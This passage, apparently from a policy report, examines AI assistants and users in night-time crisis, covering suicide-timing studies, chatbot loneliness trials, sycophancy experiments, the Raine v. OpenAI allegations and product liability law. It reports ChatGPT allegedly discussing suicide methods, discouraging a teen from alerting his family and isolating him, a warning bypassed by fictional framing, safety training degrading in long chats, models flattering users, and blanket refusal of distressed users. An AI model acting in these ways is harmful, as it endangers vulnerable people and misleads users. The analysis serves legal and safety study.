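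A man might ring a helpline four times a night because talking keeps him from drinking. If other callers are waiting, the helpline can fairly ask him to ring only twice, even if he would be worse off. It owes him an explanation and a reasonable share of its time, but it doesn't need to show that fewer calls would be good for him. On a quiet night, it could let him ring as often as he liked. If the limit were for his own benefit, the number of people waiting would be irrelevant, and the helpline would need to know whether the calls were hurting him and what he would do without them.

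The two kinds of limit also need different evidence. If the man's calls fall by half, a cap meant to free the line has worked, but the drop doesn't show that he is better off, because he may have started drinking again and given up on getting help. The early trials provide better evidence about the number and length of calls than about callers' welfare, so an operator can't cite them as proof that session limits protect its users. Legislators face the same difficulty when they limit how long a child may chat, as Adam's Law does.

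The Australian scheme is still a useful model for an operator because it is voluntary, callers know the terms in advance, and they can get help in an emergency. A user who asks an assistant to stop at midnight is making his own choice, so holding him to it later is much easier to defend than imposing a limit he never wanted. An imposed limit might count as soft paternalism if the user can't resist the urge to keep typing. It would be harder to justify if he keeps typing because he is lonely and finds that it helps.

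An assistant has no queue, but by referring users to a crisis line it can lengthen the queue there. 988 now receives more than 600,000 contacts a month. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, a service with a billion weekly users would have 1.5 million in apparent crisis each week. If a tenth of them were American and all of those Americans followed a suggestion to contact 988, which is doubtful, the line would have roughly twice as many people to help.

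### When nobody answers

Even well-established lines miss many calls. Lifeline in Australia answered 84.5% of its calls in 2019–20, and one in five went unanswered in 2021, according to *Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation*. Most US states have no permanent funding for their 988 centres.

An unanswered call could in principle lead to a claim for breach of an assumed duty, since a crisis line invites people in danger to depend on it. The claimant would first have to persuade a court that offering to answer was enough to begin the service, and then show increased risk or reliance under section 323. A woman who spent forty minutes on hold when she could have rung her brother has a plausible case for reliance, but she would have lost very little if she had hung up after a minute and rung him. Courts might also share Chief Justice Lucas's worry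 about discouraging free help, particularly when volunteers answer the phones.

The promise to answer at any hour matters morally whether or not a court would enforce it, because people who believe it may not arrange other help. It requires enough staff for foreseeable demand, some provision for overflow, and honesty about the wait, though it can't reasonably mean that every call will get through. The 988 line has national backup centres that take calls when local ones can't, and those that reported data answered about 1.16 million calls between mid-2019 and 2023. A recorded message that gives the likely wait and suggests another number costs almost nothing.

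Assistants have outages too, but their more serious failures are harder to notice. Someone who hears a phone ring unanswered knows she has to try elsewhere. Most of the models that Peart and colleagues tested missed signs of distress but still replied, so a real user would have had no reason to think anything had gone wrong. Adding servers won't fix this, so an operator that invites people to rely on its assistant at 3 a.m. has to test whether the replies are good enough for someone in danger. It also has to tell users plainly if no person is reading their messages.

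## Night-time users: what round-the-clock chatbots do for people in distress

People who can't get through to a crisis line, or would never call one, can still open an AI assistant. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked 53 American adults who had used AI during a mental health crisis to write about the occasion they remembered best. The researchers recruited these respondents through Mental Health America's website and newsletter and paid each $50. They also interviewed 16 mental health experts, six of them clinicians. Several of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which makes the assistant Copilot, though about two-thirds of the respondents had used ChatGPT.

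An event such as a bereavement, a partner's infidelity or a family row triggered the crisis for 40% of respondents. Another 28% had an existing condition that was getting worse, and 25% felt overwhelmed by life in general. Only four people said they were actively thinking of suicide.

A third of respondents turned to AI because they feared being judged by people. Almost as many (32%) had no professional or friend they could reach at the time, and 26% didn't want to burden anyone. Constant availability solves the access problem, and because software doesn't tire, it also eases the worry about being a burden. It has little to do with the fear of judgement, which doesn't depend on the time of day.

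Most respondents (79%) were satisfied with the conversation. Afterwards, 22% tried a coping exercise that the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend or relative and 16% went to sleep. One respondent called the AI a "life-saving bridge" to the morning, when their therapist was available. No respondents reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one, and one found the repeated referrals so frustrating that they gave up and went to bed.

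The experts worried about people who seek reassurance compulsively, as many with obsessive-compulsive disorder do. Each answer brings brief relief but strengthens the urge to ask again, and an assistant may keep answering all night.

Testimony like this can't show how often AI helps or harms people in crisis. Anyone who had died, or had given up on chatbots after a bad experience, was unlikely to be in the sample. The study had no comparison group, so some of the people who called a friend might have done so anyway. The researchers didn't collect transcripts, so they relied on people's memories of what the chatbot wrote. They also give no figures by time of day, despite the title. The accounts are still good evidence that some people feel an assistant got them through a bad night, and that a helpline number alone is sometimes not enough.

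### Suicide risk by hour of the day

*The Mind After Midnight*, a review of research on being awake at night, explains that the number of suicides at each hour is a misleading measure of risk because far more people are awake at noon than at 3 a.m. Most suicides happen during the day, particularly between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., but even if every waking person faced the same risk at all hours, more would die at noon than at 3 a.m.

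In *Nocturnal Wakefulness as a Previously Unrecognized Risk Factor for Suicide*, Perlis, Grandner and colleagues (2016) adjusted for the number of people awake at each hour, which they estimated from a national survey of daily activities. They analyzed 35,332 American suicides from 2003 to 2010 with a recorded time of injury, and divided that total among the 24 hours in proportion to the share of people awake. This gave the number of suicides to expect in each hour if the risk per waking person were constant.

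| Hour beginning | Share of people awake | Expected suicides | Actual suicides | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a.m. | 5.9% | 132 | 949 | 7.2 |
| 5 a.m. | 21.9% | 492 | 746 | 1.5 |
| Noon | 96.3% | 2,165 | 2,334 | 1.1 |
| 8 p.m. | 93.1% | 2,092 | 1,551 | 0.7 |
| 11 p.m. | 28.0% | 628 | 1,277 | 2.0 |

Between midnight and 6 a.m. there were 3.6 times as many suicides as expected.

In *Risk for Suicide and Homicide Peaks at Night*, Tubbs, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) analysed 78,647 suicides up to 2017. The risk per waking person peaked at 3 a.m., at about five times the daily average. The night-time rise was steeper among people aged 15 to 24 and those who had been drinking. The researchers suggest that people awake at that hour control their moods and impulses less well, and are also isolated because friends are asleep and services are closed. An assistant that is available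 at night can help with the isolation.

Both studies estimate who is awake from the general population, but suicidal people are more likely than others to be awake at night, a weakness that Tubbs and colleagues acknowledge. If suicidal people were five times as likely to be awake at 3 a.m., most of the extra risk that Perlis and colleagues found at that hour would disappear. Poor sleep therefore probably explains some of the pattern, though it would have to be very common to explain all of it.

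Two smaller studies offer some support. In *Suicidal Ideation, Cognitive Control, and Sleep in Veterans*, a pilot study of 32 people in residential treatment, participants recorded when their suicidal urges were strongest. They named most of the hours between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. more often than chance would predict. *Adult female callers' characteristics and mental health status*, a study of women who rang a hotline in Hangzhou, China, found that the risk of high-risk behaviour was about five times as high among late-night callers as among daytime callers. But women with severe depression and suicidal thoughts were more likely to ring during the day.

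For an operator, the hour alone is a weak signal of risk. Even if OpenAI's figure of 0.15% were five times as high at 3 a.m., more than 99 in 100 people using ChatGPT at that hour would show no explicit sign of suicidal intent. An operator could still reasonably take an ambiguous message more seriously at 3 a.m. than at 3 p.m. It would also need to stay alert during the day, since about 85% of the suicides that Perlis and colleagues counted happened between 6 a.m. and midnight.

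Perlis and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by helping people at risk sleep through the night and by giving them more support while they are awake. An assistant can offer that support at 3 a.m., but a long conversation may also keep the person awake.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that has bad consequences.

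The researchers did not randomise how long people talked. Participants chose that for themselves, so the trial's findings about heavy use are correlations.

| Comparison | Random? | Result after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Yes | Voice users slightly less lonely and less dependent, for the same time spent |
| Personal or open-ended topics | Yes | Personal group slightly lonelier but less dependent, for the same time spent |
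| More or less time per day | No | Heavier users lonelier and more dependent, with more problematic use and less contact with people |
| End or start of the trial | No | People slightly less lonely, but also in less contact with others |

On a four-point scale of loneliness, the groups randomly assigned to the two voices differed from the text group by only 0.03 and 0.04 points. The analysis also adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, even though the voices themselves led people to talk for longer. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can undo some of the benefit of randomising. Another version of the abstract, in Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from the experimental conditions. The type of conversation therefore probably made little difference over four weeks.

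The changes during the trial are also hard to interpret because everyone used a chatbot. Holidays or the time of year, rather than the chatbots, might have made people less lonely.

The link with heavy use was much clearer statistically, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for how lonely or dependent people had been at the start. But that adjustment can't account for what happened during the month. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have led someone both to talk to ChatGPT more and to be lonelier by the fourth.

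Even the heavy users in this trial used the chatbot fairly lightly. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Fang and colleagues also didn't record what time of day people used it, so we can learn very little from their results about someone who uses a chatbot from midnight until four.

In a smaller trial that did include people who weren't using a chatbot, researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days (*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 2026). The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming. A study of this size could easily miss a small effect, and people who chat because a researcher asked them to may differ from people who chat in despair. Still,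 the trial is some evidence that a daily chat isn't enough to isolate people.

Chatting can also help in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, talking to a companion app relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, and better than watching YouTube. Users in a week-long study felt less lonely after each session. These results are compatible with the longer trials, since an evening's relief may not change how lonely someone is a month later.

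### Following users for a year

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who had used the app intensively at first usually still did at the second survey, and had come to use it more for companionship.

Heavy use in the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being in the second. But people who used the app heavily at the time of the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. Zhang and colleagues think chatbots may displace human company, which makes users less happy. However, the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being all at once, so it can't show which changed first. Someone who had lost touch with friends during the year could have become unhappy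 and then turned to the app. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also dropped out, and heavy users were especially likely to, although the researchers tried to correct for this statistically.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) tested both directions in more than 2,000 adults from four Western countries. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. They conclude that loneliness may lead people to chatbots, which may then make them lonelier, but urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

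A Stanford study of Character.AI users found that the app might reinforce loneliness, particularly among people with limited social networks, according to ICT Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026). These people would also have the fewest alternatives if the app closed at night.

In Reddit posts, users of the companion app Replika showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than comparison groups did, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. But in separate interviews with 18 users of AI companions, many said they had started during a period of loneliness or grief, or after a break-up. Unless the comparison groups were going through similar troubles, some of the difference may have existed before the Replika users started using the app.

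### Flattering replies and the wish to return

There is better evidence that the content of replies can do harm, because researchers can randomise it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Given 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

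Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either affirmed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Compared with the other group, people whose behaviour was affirmed rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the AI more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

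The other two experiments used imaginary conflicts and found the same pattern. Flattery affected people's judgement in the same way whether the replies sounded warm or neutral, and whether or not people were told that a human had written them.

These participants weren't in crisis, and the experiments measured whether they wanted to use the AI again, not whether they did. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. The models included GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Even so, the results matter for people in distress, since 40% of the respondents in Ajmani and colleagues' survey had turned to AI over something like a quarrel or a loss. One who was having problems with her boyfriend wrote, "I don't have any support besides my boyfriend". If an assistant convinces someone like her that she did nothing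 wrong, she may be less likely to make up with the only person she could turn to the next night.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest another explanation for the link between heavy use and harm. If flattery makes people want to come back and also damages their relationships, heavy users could end up lonelier even if the extra hours had no effect. More honest replies might then reduce both the harm and the use.

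### Do more hours do more harm?

The argument that exposure to an assistant has no natural end rests partly on arithmetic. If each reply has an independent chance *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one reply in a thousand is harmful, the chance of seeing one is about 1% after ten replies and about 26% after 300. The risk would grow faster if safeguards weakened in long conversations, as the plaintiffs in Raine v. OpenAI allege.

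Helpful replies add up in the same way, however, so this arithmetic doesn't show whether a long conversation does more harm than good overall. Nor is it a reason to limit hours rather than improve replies. When harmful replies are rare, halving their rate protects a user about as much as halving the length of the conversation, without turning anyone away.

There is only weak evidence for the stronger claim that time spent with a chatbot is itself harmful because it replaces sleep and human company, though the claim is plausible. Heavier users were worse off in the MIT and OpenAI trial and in the Character.AI study, but in both cases they had chosen how much to use the chatbot. Folk and Dunn's results suggest that loneliness can precede heavier use. Each may also worsen the other. For example, a lonely man might start chatting at night, sleep badly, stop seeing his friends and then chat more.

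A randomised trial of night-time limits could help to separate these explanations. An operator could recruit adult volunteers and randomly give half of them a version that winds down conversations after midnight but still helps anyone in crisis. After a few months, researchers could compare the two groups' sleep, distress and contact with friends. The results would also help legislators considering time limits like those in Adam's Law, though findings from adults might not apply to children.

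An operator can treat a sharp rise in night-time use as a possible sign of trouble without waiting for such a trial, because it could be one whether the use causes the distress or results from it. The cause matters more when the operator decides how to respond. Stopping a man from typing all night might help if the typing is making him worse, but if he is typing because he is already in despair, it could take away the only support he has at that hour. The experts in Ajmani and colleagues' study suggested that an assistant could help a user work out whom they might talk to the next day and practise what to say, which would be sensible in either case.

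## Raine v. OpenAI: product liability for assistants

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By spring he was exchanging hundreds of messages a day with it, often late at night, and on 11 April 2025 he died by suicide. That August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Dozens of similar suits have followed. The families want courts to treat an assistant as a dangerous product, which could make its operator liable even if the operator had no special relationship with the user.

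### What the family alleges

The family's account is in the *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC based largely on Adam's chat logs. The lawyers chose which of the thousands of messages to include, and OpenAI disputes the account.

In late 2024 Adam told ChatGPT that he felt lonely and empty, and that it calmed him to know he could end his life. The complaint says ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find such thoughts comforting, whereas a person he trusted might have urged him to get help. From January it allegedly discussed methods with him. In March and April he uploaded photographs of his self-inflicted injuries, and ChatGPT recognized the injuries but continued the conversation. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family would see it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. Five days before he died, it offered to help him write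 a note to his parents. At about 4:30 a.m. on the day he died, it answered practical questions about his preparations.

The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT drew Adam away from his family. When he said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of him he chose to show, whereas it had "seen it all". A reply like this would be fairly direct evidence that an assistant displaced other help for one user, though surveys can't show whether assistants do this.

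Meanwhile, OpenAI's software was scoring the messages for signs of self-harm. It flagged 377 of them, 181 with more than 50% confidence, according to the original complaint, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. The last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations, allegedly scored 0%. The flags suggest that OpenAI had information about a danger to a particular user and ignored it, like a pharmacy that overrides an alert. The 0% score suggests that the detector was also unreliable.

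The family says OpenAI could have stopped these conversations, since ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted text. In the complaint's examples, ChatGPT refuses single requests, which is easier than deciding when to end a conversation. But refusing single requests would have prevented some of the worst replies.

### OpenAI's defence

In its answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. It also said that he got around warnings by pretending to be working on a fictional character, found information about suicide elsewhere, and told people he trusted, who he said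 ignored him. It argued that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm.

The defence about earlier suicidal thoughts concerns causation. Under California law, a defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm, so ChatGPT could be a legal cause of Adam's death without being the only one. But the family still has to show that it made a difference. In a September 2025 interview quoted in the complaint, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week probably talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves. ChatGPT has so many users that some of these deaths would occur even if it had no effect on anyone, so each family needs evidence from its own case.

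The hundred referrals help OpenAI less than they seem to, because a reply that recommends a crisis line doesn't make up for another that helps with the preparations. The referrals also make it harder to argue that the conversations showed no signs of danger, since ChatGPT was apparently responding to those signs.

The terms of use are probably OpenAI's weakest defence. Manufacturers have to plan for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI had written instructions for how ChatGPT should treat suicidal users, so it clearly expected some users to raise the subject.

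### Thirty-three coordinated cases

In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the Raines' suit with eleven others on 3 February. Coordination puts one judge in charge of the work the cases share, such as gathering OpenAI's internal documents, while each family keeps its own claim. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over.

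By 1 December 2026 that judge, Ethan Schulman, had 33 suits before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is still whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. No court appears yet to have tried any of these suits or ruled on whether OpenAI owed these users a duty of care.

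OpenAI faces similar cases in other courts. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In Florida, it is asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A federal judge in San Francisco let a suit over a murder-suicide continue alongside a related state case, but he decided only whether the two cases overlapped too much (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

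### Four ways to sue over a product

The Raines make four claims about ChatGPT as a product, as well as claims for wrongful death and unfair business practices. Two of the four rely on strict liability and two on negligence, and only the negligence claims require proof of carelessness. The family must prove causation for all four.

| Claim | What the family must show |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for a design defect | The design was unsafe, however careful OpenAI was |
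| Strict liability for failure to warn | The risk was known or knowable, users would not have recognised it, and OpenAI gave no adequate warning |
| Negligent design | A reasonable company would have designed ChatGPT differently |
| Negligent failure to warn | A reasonable company would have warned users |

Negligence and design defect claims depend on different evidence. The complaint alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week to launch GPT-4o, the model Adam used, a day before a Google event. If the family can prove this, it is strong evidence of negligence, but it has little to do with whether the design was defective, because how carefully a product was tested doesn't determine whether it is safe.

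Under the consumer-expectation test, one of California's two tests for defective design, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. For example, drivers know without an engineer's help that a car shouldn't explode at a red light. The Raines argue that ChatGPT failed this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

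The Raines have a good argument under the consumer expectations test about the replies that allegedly helped Adam prepare for suicide, since hardly any parent would expect that from a homework tool. The test is less useful for deciding how an assistant should respond to an ambiguous remark after 300 messages. Ordinary people have no settled expectations about that, and California's courts reserve the test for cases that people can judge from everyday experience.

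Under the risk-utility test, a court compares a design's dangers with its benefits. It considers how serious and likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks for users would have been. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Much would then depend on whether OpenAI could have built a safer assistant that was still useful. In tests by Peart and colleagues, two Claude models responded much better than four competitors to scattered signs of distress, which suggests that a safer design is possible now. But those were 2026 models, and a court would want to know what was feasible when GPT-4o was on the market.

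Product liability law would also help the families get around the rule that there is generally no duty to rescue. If ChatGPT is a product, they can describe its failure to intervene as a missing safety feature. A company that sells a saw without a blade guard can't defend itself by arguing that it had no duty to help the person who was injured.

### Is an app a product?

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app, which he had used for less than a year (Winston & Strawn, *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*). The defendants replied that the app was a service that produced ideas and expression, which the First Amendment protected as speech (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*).

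In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her main holding, that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, so a later court could still decide that the First Amendment protects some or all of it. The parties settled before any appeals court could review her reasoning, and her decision doesn't bind judges in California.

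Her distinction resembles the one in the mushroom case between a book's paper and its ideas. It easily classifies a missing age check as part of the app and an opinion about Stoic philosophy as expression. The reply that discouraged Adam from alerting his family is harder to classify. It consists entirely of words, but no author chose them, and the Raines say they resulted from how OpenAI trained and instructed the model. If a court treats the instructions as the design, it can examine them without punishing an idea. OpenAI could answer that rules about what an assistant may discuss are rules about expression, even if a court calls them design.

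Judges in California have disagreed about whether product liability law applies to social media, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes. In 2023 a state judge rejected product liability claims against several platforms but let a negligence claim continue. A federal judge considered the platforms' features individually and allowed some of the product claims. A ruling that ChatGPT is a service would therefore weaken the families' cases but not necessarily end them, because the families could still argue that OpenAI acted carelessly and that its own conduct increased the danger.

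### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European lawmakers have answered part of this question by statute. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product even if people use it over the internet without installing it, so an operator can't avoid the directive by calling its assistant a cloud service. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. An assistant that changes every few months may lead to disputes about which directive applies, although the new one can treat a substantially modified product as a new product.

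Liability doesn't depend on carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users, and any ability it has to keep learning. If the manufacturer still controls the product after its release, as the operator of an assistant does, courts also consider what happened during that time. Claimants can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but a user who only became lonelier would probably have no claim.

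The directive also makes it easier to prove a case against a company that holds most of the evidence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose that evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causation that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

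But the directive doesn't treat information as a product. Its introduction gives the contents of e-books and media files as examples, and an operator will presumably argue that a conversation is information too. European judges may therefore have to separate software from expression much as Conway did, although they will start with a statute that counts the software as a product.

### Constant availability, memory and long sessions

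In their complaint, the Raines allege that OpenAI designed five features to make users dependent: stored memory, humanlike mannerisms, flattery, a push to keep conversations going, and "24/7 availability capable of supplanting human relationships". The petition to coordinate the California cases repeats this list almost word for word as an allegation common to all eight original suits. The pleadings include constant availability, but always alongside other features.

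A claim based on availability alone would be difficult to win. Under the risk-utility test, the obvious alternative design is to close ChatGPT at night, and OpenAI could point to everyone who uses it safely then, including people it helps through a crisis. The Raines have asked for something narrower. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the remedies they want include automatically ending certain conversations, which would apply at any hour.

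Availability matters more as something OpenAI offered to users. The complaint quotes "I'll be here—same voice, same stillness, always ready" and calls it a promise that no human could match. Such a promise might support an assumed duty if a user relied on it. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a later suit in the same court, includes a claim for negligent undertaking, or carelessly performing an assumed duty. It is hard to decide what such a promise covers. A user could reasonably take "always ready" to mean that the assistant will reply, but it is less clear that it means someone will notice if he is in danger.

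OpenAI turned on ChatGPT's memory by default, and the complaint alleges that the system used what it stored about Adam to seem like a confidant who understood him better than anyone. It also argues that the stored evidence should have revealed an emergency. Memory could have made Adam more attached to ChatGPT while giving OpenAI a better chance to protect him. Removing memory would remove both effects, so a safer design might keep it and use it to recognise danger.

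By March 2025 Adam was allegedly spending an average of 3.7 hours a day with ChatGPT, often past 2 a.m. That is about eight times the daily use of the heaviest user in the trial by MIT and OpenAI. The Raines can use these hours as evidence that OpenAI should have noticed something was wrong, and the court doesn't have to decide how many hours are too many. Adam's Law, the statute named after him, does address the length of children's sessions directly.

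### Do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a statement saying that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a user who gets a hotline number after first mentioning suicidal intent, but many messages later gets an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

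The statement is useful to the family, but OpenAI said only that it had learned about the problem "over time", without giving a date. To prove that OpenAI failed to warn Adam, the family needs evidence that the risk was known or knowable before April 2025.

OpenAI's test results from earlier that month fit the statement. The complaint reports that GPT-4o scored 100% on a category of self-harm test with single prompts, but 73.5% in tests with several turns. The drop may overstate the effect of length, because the two tests appear to have used different material, and the material in the longer conversations may have been harder.

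In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. It also estimated that its newest models were more than 95% reliable in a separate set of long conversations. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests, judged by its own standards for a good reply. In the later tests by Peart and colleagues, GPT-5.5 still mostly missed subtler signs of distress that were spread over a conversation. A model can apparently respond well after an explicit mention of suicide and still fail to connect several faint hints.

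The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, call this weakness a "distraction" and say the main problem was a change in OpenAI's instructions to ChatGPT. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with rules requiring it to let suicidal users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". According to the complaint, ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange.

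The complaint's description of the old rule may be too broad. The passage it quotes covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't necessarily include every conversation with a suicidal person. The 2024 rules also told ChatGPT to encourage users to seek support and to give them crisis resources. Still, the dispute affects the choice of remedy. Shorter sessions or a fresh start should help if safeguards weaken over hundreds of messages, but if the instructions caused the failure, a ten-minute conversation could go just as badly.

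### What counts as a reasonable precaution?

American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of harm, *P*, the size of the loss, *L*, and the burden of a precaution, *B*. A defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours but left open whether anyone had to be there at night.

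Suppose an operator is considering an automated check for signs of suicidal intent. In this invented example, the check costs $0.001 per conversation to run. In one conversation in fifty, it also raises a false alarm that interrupts someone who is in no danger. If each false alarm costs the user $10 in lost time, help and trust, the average cost is $0.20 per conversation. Let the loss from a death be $10 million, and let *P* be the chance that the check prevents one.

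| Per conversation | One death averted per million conversations | One death averted per billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss averted (*P* × *L*) | $10 | $0.01 |
| Cost of running the check | $0.001 | $0.001 |
| Cost of false alarms to users | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Total burden (*B*) | $0.201 | $0.201 |
| Does the operator owe the check? | Yes | No |

The operator owes the check if it averts at least one death in about 50 million conversations. If it averts only one in a billion, the benefit is still ten times the running cost, so an operator that looked only at its own bills would conclude that it owed the check. But it doesn't owe the check once the burden on users is counted. Singer's thought about cheap help therefore doesn't settle what an operator owes, even when one more check costs it almost nothing.

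Better information can change the result again. Suppose the check averts only one death per billion conversations, but each of those deaths would have followed a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal intent. If such conversations are 0.15% of the total and the operator checks only those, it averts one death per 1.5 million checks, and *P* × *L* rises to about $6.67, far above the original burden. The operator would have a duty to run the check even if the burden were $5 each time. A company whose software has flagged 377 messages from one user can target its checks in this way, provided that the flags are reasonably accurate.

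Longer availability alone doesn't change the comparison, because an operator that doubles its conversations doubles both the deaths its check could avert and the burden of running it. Availability matters if it changes one more than the other, for example because people who write at 3 a.m. are in more danger or have nobody else awake to help them.

Applying the formula requires estimates of how many deaths a particular check would prevent, and nobody has good ones. Many people also object to putting a price on a life at all. But a judge or an engineer who ignores the interruptions is guessing too, because leaving them out implicitly assumes they impose no burden.

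### Would more liability make assistants refuse?

If courts punish OpenAI for letting ChatGPT stay in conversations about suicide, the company's lawyers may recommend that ChatGPT leave them. The Raines want the company to restore a firm rule of refusal. In September 2025, a group of clinicians made the related proposal that ChatGPT answer any expression of suicidal thoughts by saying that it isn't human and can't provide the support the user needs, and that the user should contact someone they trust or call 988.

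Some users would follow that advice, but others would have nowhere else to go. None of the respondents in Ajmani and colleagues' survey reported contacting a helpline. Someone who has finally described her despair may also take a refusal as another rejection. Chief Justice Lucas had a similar worry about counselling by pastors. The worry is more serious for a service with a billion users, because one cautious rule would turn all of them away at once.

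An assistant can listen to a teenager in distress at 4 a.m. without giving the replies the Raines complain about most, such as discussing methods, offering to draft a note or advising him to hide his plans from his family. Liability for those replies gives an operator a reason to remove them and keep the rest. An operator that refused everyone in distress would also lose customers and attract bad publicity.

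This answer is less reassuring in borderline cases. A company can't always predict which sympathetic replies a jury will later consider encouragement, and refusing is legally safer because of the rule on rescue. If someone dies after ChatGPT helped him, his parents can sue over the words in the log, but they have a much weaker claim if it turned him away, and may never learn that he tried to use it.

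The choice of legal test can reduce this imbalance. Under the risk-utility test and the Hand formula, the harm that refusals do to other users counts against the safer design, so OpenAI could defend a decision to keep talking by showing that it helps more people than it hurts. The consumer-expectation test leaves less room for that evidence because it depends only on whether this product was as safe as people expect. A court worried about refusals therefore has a reason to limit the consumer-expectation test to replies that no ordinary user would accept, such as help with suicide preparations, and to judge the decision to continue a conversation by its risks and benefits.

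## Adam's Law: limits on how long a child may chat

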